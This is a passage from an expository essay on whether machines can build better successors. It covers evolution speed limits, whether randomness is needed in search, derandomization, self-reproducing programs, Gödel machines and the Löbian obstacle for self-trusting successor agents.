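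Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 with a different measure, based on how much a species' visible traits vary. For example, a species gains one bit if it goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to only blue eyes. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022) restates the limit as about log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits per generation, where *N* is the number of offspring per pair. Four offspring allow one bit and 16 allow three, shared among all the species' traits. The limit applies only to the long-term average, because a lost organ can return quickly if its genes are still intact. Worden says the derivation is not rigorous.

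In 1999 David MacKay reached a very different result for populations with recombination, in which a child combines parts of two parents' descriptions. Each description in his model has *G* bits, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation, and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With recombination, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits.

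Suppose that *G* is a million and the bits start at random. The descriptions have 500,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 500, so keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 400. Without recombination, the population soon consists of near-copies of its best members, and further gains have to wait for helpful mutations. Recombination restores the spread by mixing good bits from different parents. Gaining the missing 500,000 bits takes on the order of 1,000 generations with recombination, compared with about 500,000 at one bit per generation.

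Worden replies that MacKay never defines a useful measure of information, but a better definition would not remove the disagreement. At the end of MacKay's process, nearly every member of the population has nearly every good bit. If each bit were a visible trait like eye colour, the population would have gained about *G* bits by Worden's own measure.

Worden also objects that good bits don't simply add up in living things. He says fitness is at least a product of many terms, since a chain of chemical reactions needs every enzyme to work. But a product alone doesn't undermine MacKay's result. If every good bit multiplies fitness by 1.01, members with more good bits still rank higher, and MacKay's selection uses only the ranking. Worden's objection is much stronger where one missing part makes all the others useless, because members with most of the parts then score no better than members with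 none.

Recombination should therefore help most when a machine's parts improve its performance more or less independently. If one machine has a better motor and another has a better sensor, their child can inherit both. Without recombination, one improvement has to arise again in the line that already has the other.

### Comparing the speeds

In all these models, improvement is fast when the test rewards partial progress and later changes can build on it. Powerful mutations don't remove the need for an informative test, as parities show. But the models differ so much in other ways that their speeds are not directly comparable:

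| Model | What a change can do | What the test reveals | Unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1) algorithm | Flip bits independently | Whether the copy is at least as good | One test |
| Chaitin | Run any program | Whether the new program halts with a bigger number | One mutation |
| Valiant | Run any efficient program | Roughly how often the variant is right | One generation, with many tests |
| MacKay | Flip bits or combine two parents | Which half of the children is fitter | One generation, with many tests |

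The last column can change the comparison considerably. On a million bits, the (1+1) algorithm needs about 38 million tests. If 10,000 children per generation are enough for MacKay's method, 1,000 generations take 10 million tests. Recombination still needs fewer tests, but its advantage is much smaller than when measured in generations.

The models also differ in how reliably they preserve gains. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015) applied run-time analysis to natural populations, but only where mutations are so rare that each one spreads or dies out before the next arrives. In such populations a harmful mutation can spread by chance, while the (1+1) algorithm never accepts one when its test is fixed.

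These calculations leave out the time needed to build a machine. If building and testing one took a day, doing the 19,000 tries for a 1,000-bit description one after another would take 52 years. A population that reproduces in parallel could run 10,000 tests in a day, but it would need materials for 10,000 machines.

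## Whether the randomness itself is needed

The (1+1) algorithm, Chaitin's random evolution and MacKay's populations all produce new variants at random. An old objection implies that a fixed list of changes would not work as well, because a machine that only follows rules can't produce anything its designer did not put into it.

Ada Lovelace gave this objection its best-known form in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Von Neumann's "degenerative" chain, in which every machine is simpler than its maker, applies the same idea to machines that build other machines.

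### Ashby's answer

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, replied in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He argued that it can if random input supplies possibilities the designer never considered and the machine keeps those that work. According to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, which reprints several of Ashby's papers, he concluded that a machine's true designer is its builder together with the environment that sends it information.

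Ashby took the idea further in a 1956 paper on what he called an intelligence amplifier. He thought new ideas were easy to produce. One short trigonometric equation, for example, has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, there are 50<sup>13</sup>, or about 2<sup>73</sup>, possible strings. Ashby read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as binary digits, and calculated that the molecules in one cubic centimetre produce the correct equation more than 100,000 times a second. A doodling child could write it too, but would write false equations just as readily. Some mathematical training makes the child "not more but less productive", because the child stops writing the false equations.

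The hard part is selecting the right answer, and Ashby thought a person could delegate it. Someone who chooses between two plumbers, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit selection. A secretary who then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000 makes a selection of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can specify what would count as a solution and leave a machine to find one among far more possibilities than the designer could examine.

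Ashby had already built a small machine of this kind, the Homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another, and four needles that were supposed to rest in the middle. When the needles strayed, the machine changed its own settings until the needles were stable again. It had about 300,000 combinations of settings, and Ashby had not worked out which would succeed.

The settings came from a table of random numbers that Ashby had supplied, so apart from ordinary electrical noise the Homeostat was deterministic. It still found combinations that he had not foreseen. The secretary doesn't need chance either, since the directory is in alphabetical order. Ashby argues convincingly that selection can find things the designer did not know, but his argument is a much weaker reason for getting the possibilities from a random source.

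### What a deterministic program can add

Lovelace's objection has an exact modern counterpart. The descriptive complexity of an output is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. If a program runs for *t* steps without any random or outside input, then

complexity of the output ≤ length of the program + log<sub>2</sub> *t* + a small correction.

The proof is that anyone who has the program and the number *t* can get the output by running the program for *t* steps. Writing down *t* takes about log<sub>2</sub> *t* bits, and the correction covers the instructions for running the program this way.

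A million-bit program that runs for a billion billion steps can therefore add only about 60 bits. But a machine that tosses a coin a million times and records the results almost certainly adds close to a million, because fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible records can be shortened by more than ten bits. In this sense Lovelace was right about machines that get no input. For example, however long evoloops collide and compete, their world is never much more complex than its rules, its starting pattern and the number of steps it has run, taken together.

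But a more complex machine is not necessarily more capable. A record of a million coin tosses is about as complex as a million bits can be, yet it does nothing, like von Neumann's scrap heap. A perfect chess program is simple to describe: it follows every line of play to the end of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Someone who plays chess badly could write that program, and it would easily beat them if it had enough time, though choosing even the first move would take impractically long.

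The same goes for successors. Suppose a designer has a program that can score any other program of up to a million bits. "The first program in alphabetical order with the highest score" is a complete description of the best successor, and it is hardly longer than the scoring program itself. The limit on complexity therefore allows a deterministic machine to find this successor, but testing some 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> candidates would take too long.

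Computation can also make implicit knowledge usable. Turing wrote in 1950 that people who think machines can't surprise us wrongly assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is a recent example. An internal research model found the algorithm, which disproved a hypothesis that complexity theorists had relied on since 1999. The result had always followed from ordinary mathematics, but the model's makers could not have told it the answer.

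Finally, most machines get input from their surroundings. A sensor that records 1,000 bits a second takes in about 86 million bits a day. Random numbers can add complexity at the same rate, but they carry no information about the surroundings. An evolving population gets that information by testing variants, and a test provides just as much of it whether the variant came from a random mutation or from the next line of a list.

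### Turing's random element

Turing thought randomness was useful in a learning machine. In 1948 he described one kind, the P-type machine, whose design Muehlenbein explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*. The machine has a table of situations, and in each it must choose between alternatives 0 and 1. Where the table has no entry yet, the machine chooses at random and marks the choice as tentative. A pleasure signal makes its tentative choices permanent, and a pain signal erases them. If the machine always tried 0 first, it would repeat the same choices after every pain signal and never learn.

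In 1950 Turing compared random and systematic search with a puzzle: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. You could try 51, 52 and so on, or pick numbers at random. Systematic search requires keeping track of your place, and you may have to work through a large block without any solutions. Random search avoids the record-keeping but may repeat a number, which matters little if there are many solutions. Turing expected learning to be a problem with many solutions, so he thought the random method was probably better for it. He added that systematic search is impossible in evolution, because there is no way to keep track of which combinations of genes have already been tried.

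His puzzle has only one solution, 81, so it's easy to work out how long each method takes:

| Method | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| Count up from 51 | 31 |
| Count down from 199 | 119 |
| Random, without repeats | 75 on average |
| Random, with repeats | 149 on average |
| Perfect squares only, from 64 upward | 2 |

Random search is slower than counting in the right direction. It is faster than counting in the wrong direction only if it never repeats a number, which requires remembering the numbers already tried. Random search, with or without repeats, and counting in either direction are all far slower than noticing that the answer must be a perfect square.

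Turing wanted the experimenter who teaches his child machine to use this kind of insight, and not only random mutations. He also did not want to rely on trial and reward alone, because the information that reaches the learner that way, as Muehlenbein quotes him, "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied". He therefore wanted the machine to understand some language, so that the teacher could tell it things. He did put chance into the learner, because it starts out knowing almost nothing.

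### The case against noise

Eliezer Yudkowsky believes there is nearly always something to notice, like the perfect squares. In *Worse Than Random* (2008), he imagines a lock with 160,000 combinations. Someone who keeps trying 0-0-0-0 will probably never open it, while someone who guesses randomly will need 160,000 tries on average. Random guessing does better only because the first method ignores the obvious fact that a combination that failed once will fail again. Someone who uses this fact will try the combinations in order, which takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000.

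Yudkowsky concludes from this that, in general, adding noise improves a method only if some step of it does worse than chance, and that anyone who knows which step that is should be able to replace it with something better than chance. For example, suppose a neural network has seen 70 blue cards and 30 red ones, and predicts blue with 90 percent probability because it adjusts too strongly to each card. Mixing random cards into its training can bring the prediction down to 70 percent. Smaller adjustments would do the same without hiding any real pattern in the order of the cards.

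Yudkowsky applies the rule to evolutionary search as well. A program that mutates a good design and tests the result relies on good designs having good neighbours. It uses random numbers only for choices the programmer doesn't know how to make. If the search works badly, the programmer changes how it chooses neighbours and "does not go in search of better noise". Yudkowsky concludes that the power of natural selection comes from selection, not mutation. One reader replied that the power of an engine must then come from the fuel. The reply is fair because selection can do nothing without variants, but it doesn't show that the variants must be random.

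Yudkowsky's second essay, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, discusses a case where a proof seems to favour random choice. A program answers yes-or-no questions by combining the advice of *n* experts, who all start with equal weight. It gives the answer whose supporters have more total weight, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. If the best expert makes *m* mistakes, the program makes at most 2.41(*m* + log<sub>2</sub> *n*). If it instead chooses its answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, it makes at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n* on average. With 100 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, the limits are 64 and 37.

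Both limits apply to the worst possible series of questions. For the deterministic program, this is one where experts with barely more than half the weight are wrong whenever the program errs, and no expert is wrong when the program is right, so the program learns as little as possible. Only an opponent who could predict the program's answers would be likely to produce such a series. If the opponent also knew the random numbers in advance, the lower limit would no longer hold. Yudkowsky predicted that the deterministic program would do better on ordinary problems, and a reader who simulated independent experts found that it did.

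Another reader, Nominull, gave the most general form of the argument. A randomized method is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of them does at least as well as the average. The argument requires only that the environment respond to what the method does, not to how it decides.

### Replies from Aaronson and others

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that argument for cases where the probabilities of different problems are known. But proving that a good deterministic method exists doesn't provide one. Some fixed list of mutations would turn a blank program into an excellent one, but anyone who could write that list would already have the excellent program. Schützenberger's distinction between whether a path exists and how likely it is to be found also applies here.

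Aaronson's own objection concerned cases where the probabilities are unknown. Suppose exactly a quarter of the bits in a million-bit string are 1s, and they are either all in the left half or all in the right half. Any deterministic method has to check 250,001 bits of some strings to find out which half contains the 1s. A method that checks bits at random finds a 1 after about four tries on average, whatever the string.

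Yudkowsky answered that "worst case" here means an adversarial superintelligence that can read everything in your mind except the random bits. Aaronson replied that he doesn't think the world is adversarial, but he doesn't claim to know what inputs he will get, and he sees no reason to assume a particular distribution when a method works without one.

Ordinary inputs can trigger an algorithm's worst case even when no opponent chooses them. Quicksort picks one item in a list, separates the smaller items from the larger ones and then sorts each part the same way. If it always picks the first item, the worst possible input is a list that is already sorted, and people often have such lists. For a million items it then needs about 500 billion comparisons. If it picks items at random, it needs about 25 million. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that worst-case inputs come up often because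 a short program's worst input usually has a short description too, and simple patterns are far more common in the world than arbitrary ones.

This applies to mutation as well. In the twelve-line program, lines 1 to 5 do the copying, so someone who tests deletions from line 1 downward will ruin several copies before reaching the sorting code. In a program with a million lines, the copying code could be long enough to use up all the available tests. A designer can avoid this risk by picking lines at random, or by starting elsewhere if they know where the copying code is.

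*The Power of Noise* (2014), an essay that mostly sides with Aaronson, adds that the opponent doesn't have to be superintelligent, since anyone losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing on average by playing at random. Its example of a controlled trial is more useful for comparing two successors. If the tester assigns tasks by some rule, one machine may get easier tasks for a reason nobody noticed. With many tasks, random assignment makes this unlikely to matter much. So a designer may have good reason to use random numbers in the tests even if the variants come from a list.

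Yudkowsky himself allows exceptions where someone is trying to predict you, and where using all your knowledge would take more computing than it saves. The second exception is very common. There are about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> ways to change three symbols in a description of a million binary symbols. If a machine tries a million of them at random, the chance that it repeats any is about three in a million, so recording its tries would waste memory. With only 1,000 possible changes, working through a list is better because it covers them all in 1,000 tries, whereas random choices take about 7,500 on average.

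The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to beat random sampling in the way Yudkowsky's rule suggests, a goal set out in its 2025 *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate a neural network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates the average from the network's structure, without running it. The method is more accurate than sampling on wide networks of a simple type whose weights are still random. ARC has not yet extended it to trained networks, a step the paper calls essential for practical use. So far this supports both sides, because a better deterministic method existed, but finding it took a research programme, and sampling already works on every network.

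### Can every random method be replaced?

Complexity theorists study a precise version of this question, which is whether P = BPP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and BPP is the class that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error on every input. For instance, the standard quick test for prime numbers wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 40 independent repetitions all wrongly pass it less than once in 10<sup>24</sup>. If P = BPP, every such algorithm has a deterministic replacement that takes at most polynomially longer. Most researchers believe that P = BPP, but nobody has proved it.

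*Derandomization* means finding these replacements. One general method uses a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program that expands a short starting value, or seed, into a long string that passes for random. Suppose an algorithm needs a million random bits and a generator can make them from a 40-bit seed. Running the algorithm once for each of the 2<sup>40</sup> seeds and taking the majority answer eliminates chance, but if each run takes a second, the whole process takes about 35,000 years. A proof that P = BPP might therefore make little difference in practice.

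Good enough generators exist if some problems are hard enough. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that P = BPP if at least one problem that is solvable in exponential time also requires exponentially large circuits. In October 2026, however, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved a different assumption about hardness, the exponential-time hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for *n* variables needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps, for some constant *c* above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs only about

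2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>

steps, apart from a polynomial factor, and also counts the solutions.

This does not undermine Impagliazzo and Wigderson's result. Their hard problem can be any problem solvable in exponential time, including ones much harder than 3-SAT, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't give small circuits for all of those. It does affect some related work. *On Exponential-Time Hypotheses, Derandomization, and Circuit Lower Bounds*, by Chen, Rothblum and colleagues, shows that if 3-SAT takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms, deterministic algorithms can simulate BPP in nearly polynomial time on average. The new algorithms are deterministic, so they disprove that assumption as well. This removes one argument for derandomization without showing that derandomization is impossible. The paper also shows that fairly mild hypotheses have far-reaching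 consequences, so a weaker assumption about a harder problem might replace the one about 3-SAT.

### Evolution on pseudo-random numbers

Simulated evolution normally uses pseudo-random numbers, so restarting a run from the same seed repeats every mutation. If the seed has 32 bits, the run uses at most 32 bits of randomness, even if it contains a billion mutations.

There is good reason to expect a deterministic generator to work as well as true randomness. If 46 percent of populations evolved EQU with truly random mutations, but only 10 percent did with a generator's numbers, running the simulation many times would distinguish those numbers from random ones. A generator that passes every test that takes about that long to run must therefore give about the same success rate. Ordinary generators have no such guarantee, and Aaronson notes that people have run into strange problems with them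 in simulations. But if a simulation fails with one generator and works with another, it needs a better generator, which can also be deterministic.

Selection seems to need a varied supply of trials that doesn't depend on already knowing the answer. McMullin (1992), in *Artificial Knowledge*, follows the philosopher Karl Popper in calling this "unjustified variation" and holds that knowledge can grow only through such variation and selective retention. A systematic list of trials can also be unjustified in this sense. For very short programs, a complete list is practical, and an exhaustive search found all 914 eight-instruction replicators in Avida.

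Physical machines are different because copying already introduces some random errors, whereas a device that worked through a list of changes would need its own parts and a place in the machine's description. A designer who wants variation in such machines may do best to leave some errors uncorrected.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose three designs, A, B and C, can each pass or fail, and all eight combinations of results are equally likely. Whether A passes or fails when you test it, B and C each pass in half of the remaining cases. So a rule such as "stay close to a success" finds no more passes than "move away from a success". The theorem extends this to any finite number of designs and scores, provided that no method tests the same design twice.

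The theorem implies that mutating the best design so far beats guessing only if the scores of similar designs are related. Ashby (1953), in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, had already noted that in an environment without constraints, the brain can do no better than search at random. His 1956 paper illustrates the value of a constraint with black squares on a board. When the black squares are scattered without a pattern, finding one takes about 3.6 tries on average. If the searcher knows that whole quarters of the board are white, it can jump elsewhere after two white squares in a row, and the average falls to about 2.4.

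The theorem averages over every possible assignment of scores to designs, and nearly all of these have no pattern, so it doesn't show that all methods are equally good on the problems people have. If the designs are 1,000 bits long and each either passes or fails, a typical assignment can only be written down as a table of 2<sup>1,000</sup> entries. Any test that someone can run has a far shorter description, which is the testing program itself. The theorem also doesn't favour random search, which only ties with the other methods and does worse if it tests the same design more than once.

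William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, argued in 2002 that the theorems show evolution can't produce complex designs unless an intelligence supplies the information. This applies Lovelace's objection to nature. The theorems imply that a successful search depends on some pattern in the problem, but not that anyone put the pattern there. Ashby thought that one common pattern, continuity, came from the physical world, where a small change in a cause often makes a small change in the effect. Constraints can also come from earlier experience, as when a language model proposes changes to a program based on the code it learned from.

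Ashby's last example compares the sizes of these effects. Suppose that a solution has 1,000 components with 100 options each. If only complete solutions can be tested, there are 10<sup>2,000</sup> possibilities to search. If each component can be tested separately, 100,000 tests are enough, which take a little over a day at one per second. Switching from random guesses to a list without repeats only halves the average number of tries.

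## Designing a better successor by proof

A simple proof shows, without running the twelve-line sorting program, that its last pass is unnecessary for any list. Tests on ten-number lists can't establish this, because the mutant that always makes nine passes would also succeed on them, though it can fail on longer lists. If a machine could prove such things about itself, it could design better successors without random changes. It would first need a complete description of itself.

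### Programs that can use their own text

This one-line Python program prints itself exactly:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The quoted text is a template with one blank, marked `%r`, and a double percent sign that prints as a single one. The expression `c % c` fills the blank with the template itself, in quotation marks, and the result is the whole program. Unlike Avida's self-copiers, this program never reads its own code from memory. It uses the template once as a pattern to follow and once as text to copy, just as von Neumann's machine uses its description. Zhang and colleagues match `c % c` to von Neumann's constructor, `%r` to his copier and `print` to his control. The trick doesn't depend on Python's quotation marks, because Moss's *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs* gets the same results on a simple machine without any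 device for quoting.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene had proved a general version, now called the second recursion theorem. For any computable rule *f* that turns the text of one program into the text of another, there is a program *e* that does exactly what the program *f*(*e*) does.

To find *e*, let *d*(*u*) be the program "run *u* on its own text, then run whatever program comes out". Let *v* be a program that computes *f*(*d*(*u*)) from *u*, and let *e* be *d*(*v*). When *e* runs, it first runs *v* on *v*'s own text. This produces *f*(*d*(*v*)), which is *f*(*e*), and *e* then runs that program.

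If *f*(*x*) is the program "print *x*", then *e* prints itself. If *f*(*x*) is "simulate *x* for 1,000 steps and report what happens", then *e* simulates itself. In effect, programmers can write any program as if it had access to its own text.

Kleene told the computer scientist John Case that he had used the theorem to understand von Neumann's construction. Case recalls in *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical* that he was amazed, because he had done the reverse.

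The offspring doesn't have to be an exact copy. This program prints one in which *n* is 2, which prints one in which *n* is 3, and so on:

```
n = 1; c = 'n = %d; c = %r; print(c %% (n + 1, c))'; print(c % (n + 1, c))
```

Every difference between one generation and the next is planned. In 1974 Case designed other lineages of this kind, including some that return to the original machine after any chosen number of generations. In others, all the machines do the same work but the *n*th descendant is sterile. He suggested engineering organisms for pest control in this way, so that they would die out on schedule if they became pests themselves.

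### Myhill's line of theorem provers

The logician John Myhill had already described a planned lineage of improving machines in his 1964 paper *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction*. Case reports that these machines evolve deterministically, that each generation is a better automatic theorem prover than the last, and that Myhill did not use a recursion theorem to construct them.

The standard illustration relies on Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a computable list of axioms includes basic arithmetic and is consistent (never leads to a contradiction), it can't prove its own consistency. Let T<sub>0</sub> be the usual axioms of arithmetic. Let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> plus the statement "T<sub>0</sub> is consistent", let T<sub>2</sub> be T<sub>1</sub> plus "T<sub>1</sub> is consistent", and so on. Machine *n* proves theorems from T<sub>*n*</sub> and builds machine *n*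 + 1. Each machine can prove everything its parent can, as well as the consistency of its parent's axioms, which its parent can't prove.

So machines can build better machines forever without any randomness. This stays within the limit on what a deterministic program can add, because the machines differ only in the number *n*, and the millionth successor needs only about 20 more bits than the first.

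But this improvement is very narrow. Each new axiom is the statement that a search for a contradiction will never find one. It may shorten some other proofs, but it won't help with a task like sorting a list. The designer could also have built the millionth machine directly, without building the ones before it.

A more serious weakness is that no machine in the line can justify the axiom it gives its successor. The justification is the designer's confidence that T<sub>0</sub> is true. Suppose the designer starts instead with T<sub>0</sub> plus the false statement "T<sub>0</sub> is inconsistent". These axioms are consistent, but they prove that they are inconsistent. Adding the statement that they are consistent therefore creates a contradiction. The first successor can then prove any statement, including 0 = 1, so it counts as an improvement by Myhill's standard of proving more.

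### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's design, which he set out in *Gödel Machines*, a technical report first issued in 2003, uses proof to decide whether a change is worth making. The machine starts with a program that works on its ordinary tasks, a proof searcher, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the rewards it can earn, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the rules of probability. They also define the machine's utility, which is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. As Zhang and colleagues lay it out, the machine then works like this:

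1. The task program and the proof searcher run side by side. The searcher tries one small program after another, each of which attempts to write a proof.
2. The searcher wants a proof of one kind of statement: that switching to a particular new program at time *t* gives higher utility than not switching.
3. A checker confirms that the proof is valid and that time *t* has not passed.
4. The new program takes over. It can overwrite everything except the clock and the inputs, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

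Schmidhuber calls every such rewrite globally optimal. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better also proves that waiting isn't worthwhile. A hill-climbing program that accepts any small gain has no such guarantee. However, the proof compares the new program only with what the old one would have gone on to do, so it doesn't establish that the new program is the best possible. The proof is also only as good as the axioms and the definition of utility.

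To drop the unnecessary pass from its sorting code, a Gödel machine would have to prove three things. The first is that *n* − 1 passes are enough, and the proof is short. The second is that the switch will save more time on future lists than it takes to make, so the machine needs an axiom about how many lists to expect. The third is that switching won't harm its chances of finding better rewrites later, which should be manageable to prove if the new program keeps the old searcher.

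Proofs about bigger changes are much harder to find because the searcher gives less time to longer proof-writing programs. If each extra bit halves a program's share, a 60-bit program gets about one step in 10<sup>18</sup>. Schmidhuber's search is optimal up to a constant factor, but for this program that factor is about 10<sup>18</sup>. The machine can reduce it by rewriting the searcher, but only after the original, slow searcher has found a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

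AI systems have become good at finding proofs, as the new 3-SAT algorithm shows, so slow search may matter less than it did in 2003. But neither better provers nor unlimited computing power would supply missing axioms, and nobody has a complete and correct list of axioms about customers, weather or other machines. If the list leaves out too much, the useful theorems don't follow from it, and if it is wrong, the machine can prove that a harmful change is beneficial. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes Schmidhuber's own statement that the machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove".

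### Why a cautious machine builds a weaker successor

Suppose a machine reasons from axioms T and makes a change only after proving it safe, where "safe" means that the changed program never prints a list in the wrong order. Suppose also that it is designing a successor that will use the same rule and axioms to make its own changes. Because the parent can't predict which proofs the successor will find, it needs a guarantee that any change T proves safe really is safe.

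Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents the parent from proving this guarantee. It states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", T also proves P. Let P be the false statement that it is safe to replace "swap if larger" with "swap if smaller". If the parent could prove its guarantee for this change, by Löb's theorem T would prove that the change is safe. The same argument applies to every change, so a parent that could prove the whole guarantee could prove that any change is safe.

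Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, says they were studying agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles. *Tiling Agents*, a short explanation of the idea, says that if all the agents share the same axioms, an agent can trust the next only by proving that the next agent's conclusions will be true.

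The obstacle disappears if the successor has weaker axioms. In the series from Myhill's illustration, a machine that uses T<sub>10</sub> can approve one that uses T<sub>9</sub>. Suppose T<sub>9</sub> proves that a change is safe. If the changed program printed some list in the wrong order, T<sub>9</sub> could also prove that by working through the run step by step, so T<sub>9</sub> would be inconsistent. T<sub>10</sub> includes the axiom that T<sub>9</sub> is consistent, so the T<sub>10</sub> machine can conclude that the change is safe. The T<sub>9</sub> machine can approve a T<sub>8</sub> machine in the same way, and so on. Myhill's machines can move up the series only because they don't check their successors.

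In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) proves a more general result of this kind for idealized machines that know every consequence of what they know. He ranks these machines by ordinals, which extend the whole numbers to infinite values. A program that prints nothing has rank 0. If a program prints only programs that have ranks, its rank is the lowest one above all of theirs. For example, a program that prints programs of every finite rank, and no others, has the first infinite rank. A machine's rank is the lowest one above the ranks of all the programs that it knows have ranks.

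Suppose a machine creates a successor, knows the successor's code, and knows that everything the successor asserts is true. The parent can write a program that prints every ranked program the successor would ever list. This program has the same rank as the successor, and the parent knows that the program has a rank, so the parent must rank higher than the successor. Ranks are ordinals, which can't decrease forever, so a line of machines that each know this much about their successors must end.

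Random numbers don't help here. If the parent picks the successor at random but knows that the result will be truthful, it must know this about every possible result, so it outranks them all. Alexander's solution is to have two machines write parts of the successor and keep their code secret from each other. But a single machine that made both parents would normally still outrank their child.

This revives the factory intuition that machines can only build simpler things, but only for a special kind of knowledge. Alexander says the successor may still be much faster than its parent and better at solving problems.

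### Ways around the obstacle

One practical answer is to start with a very large *n*. A machine that uses T<sub>*n*</sub> with *n* equal to a trillion needs only about 40 bits to store *n*, and its descendants can drop one level per generation for a trillion generations. Even the weakest of them would have all the usual axioms of arithmetic. The loss would hardly matter in engineering, though no machine in the line could approve an exact copy of itself or adopt stronger axioms.

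Logicians have also constructed infinite series of ever weaker axioms. Alexander argues that these constructions don't apply to machines that understand sufficiently strong mathematical languages.

The obstacle also arises only when the parent must rely on proofs it hasn't seen. A parent can prove directly that a sorter with *n* − 1 passes works, because it can examine everything that program will do. A Gödel machine meets the obstacle when the benefit of a rewrite depends on what the new searcher will prove later. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited time and memory.

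A more ambitious reply is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but that he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. One consequence is a form of self-trust. Roughly, the method's current probability for a statement, given that its later probability for that statement will be above 90 percent, is already about 90 percent or more.

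This is about as much self-trust as anyone could reasonably want. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the known method is far too slow to use. The guarantee also covers only the same reasoner's later opinions, so a successor with a different design would need a separate argument.

Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations. Demski and colleagues call their results basic, so the problem is smaller than in 2013 but still open.

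### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang carry von Neumann's critical size over to self-improving language models. Their "introspection threshold" is the point at which a system can simulate its own working well enough to find and correct its faults. Their paper mixes theorems about idealized programs with conjectures about real systems:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A program that can simulate and rewrite itself can turn into any other program through a series of working versions | Proved |
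| A self-contained program that can compute any change to itself must hold a description of itself and an interpreter for it | Proved |
| With a proof searcher and a proof checker as its parts, such a program is equivalent to a Gödel machine | Proved |
| No procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it is an improvement | Proved |
| Systems below the threshold stall or get worse, and systems above it can keep improving | Conjectured |
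| Nothing yet shows that language models have crossed the threshold | Judgment based on a review of experiments |

The theorem in the first row is weaker than it sounds. In the proof, the program steps through every possible text in order of length, stores each one as data, and installs the target program when it reaches it. It accepts every change along the way. Reaching a particular million-bit program could take around 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> steps, and the same method could also reach a terrible program.

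Zhang and colleagues infer that a safety rule in the program's own code is never permanently protected, so a rule that must always hold has to be stored where the program can't change it. This is good advice, but the theorem shows only that some series of changes would remove the rule, not how likely that series is.

The second theorem assumes that nothing outside the program supplies its text. This excludes a lot of real software. An AI agent that can open its own source files does not need to carry a separate description, and neither does an Avida program.

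The theorem also excludes random mutation, which Zhang and colleagues equate with von Neumann's degenerative case. They misread him, because in his lecture random changes to the description were the only source of novelty for machines above the critical size.

Myhill's line of machines is hard to reconcile with the conjecture. The machines need descriptions of their successors, but they can keep improving forever without simulating themselves or looking for faults. A defender of the conjecture could reply that proving more theorems is too narrow to count as self-improvement, but the conjecture would then depend on a measure of improvement that nobody has supplied. Von Neumann left his question about evolution open for a similar reason.

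### Why no general method can recognize improvements

Improvement is undecidable because no procedure can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. This more general result is Rice's theorem, which *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives from the recursion theorem.

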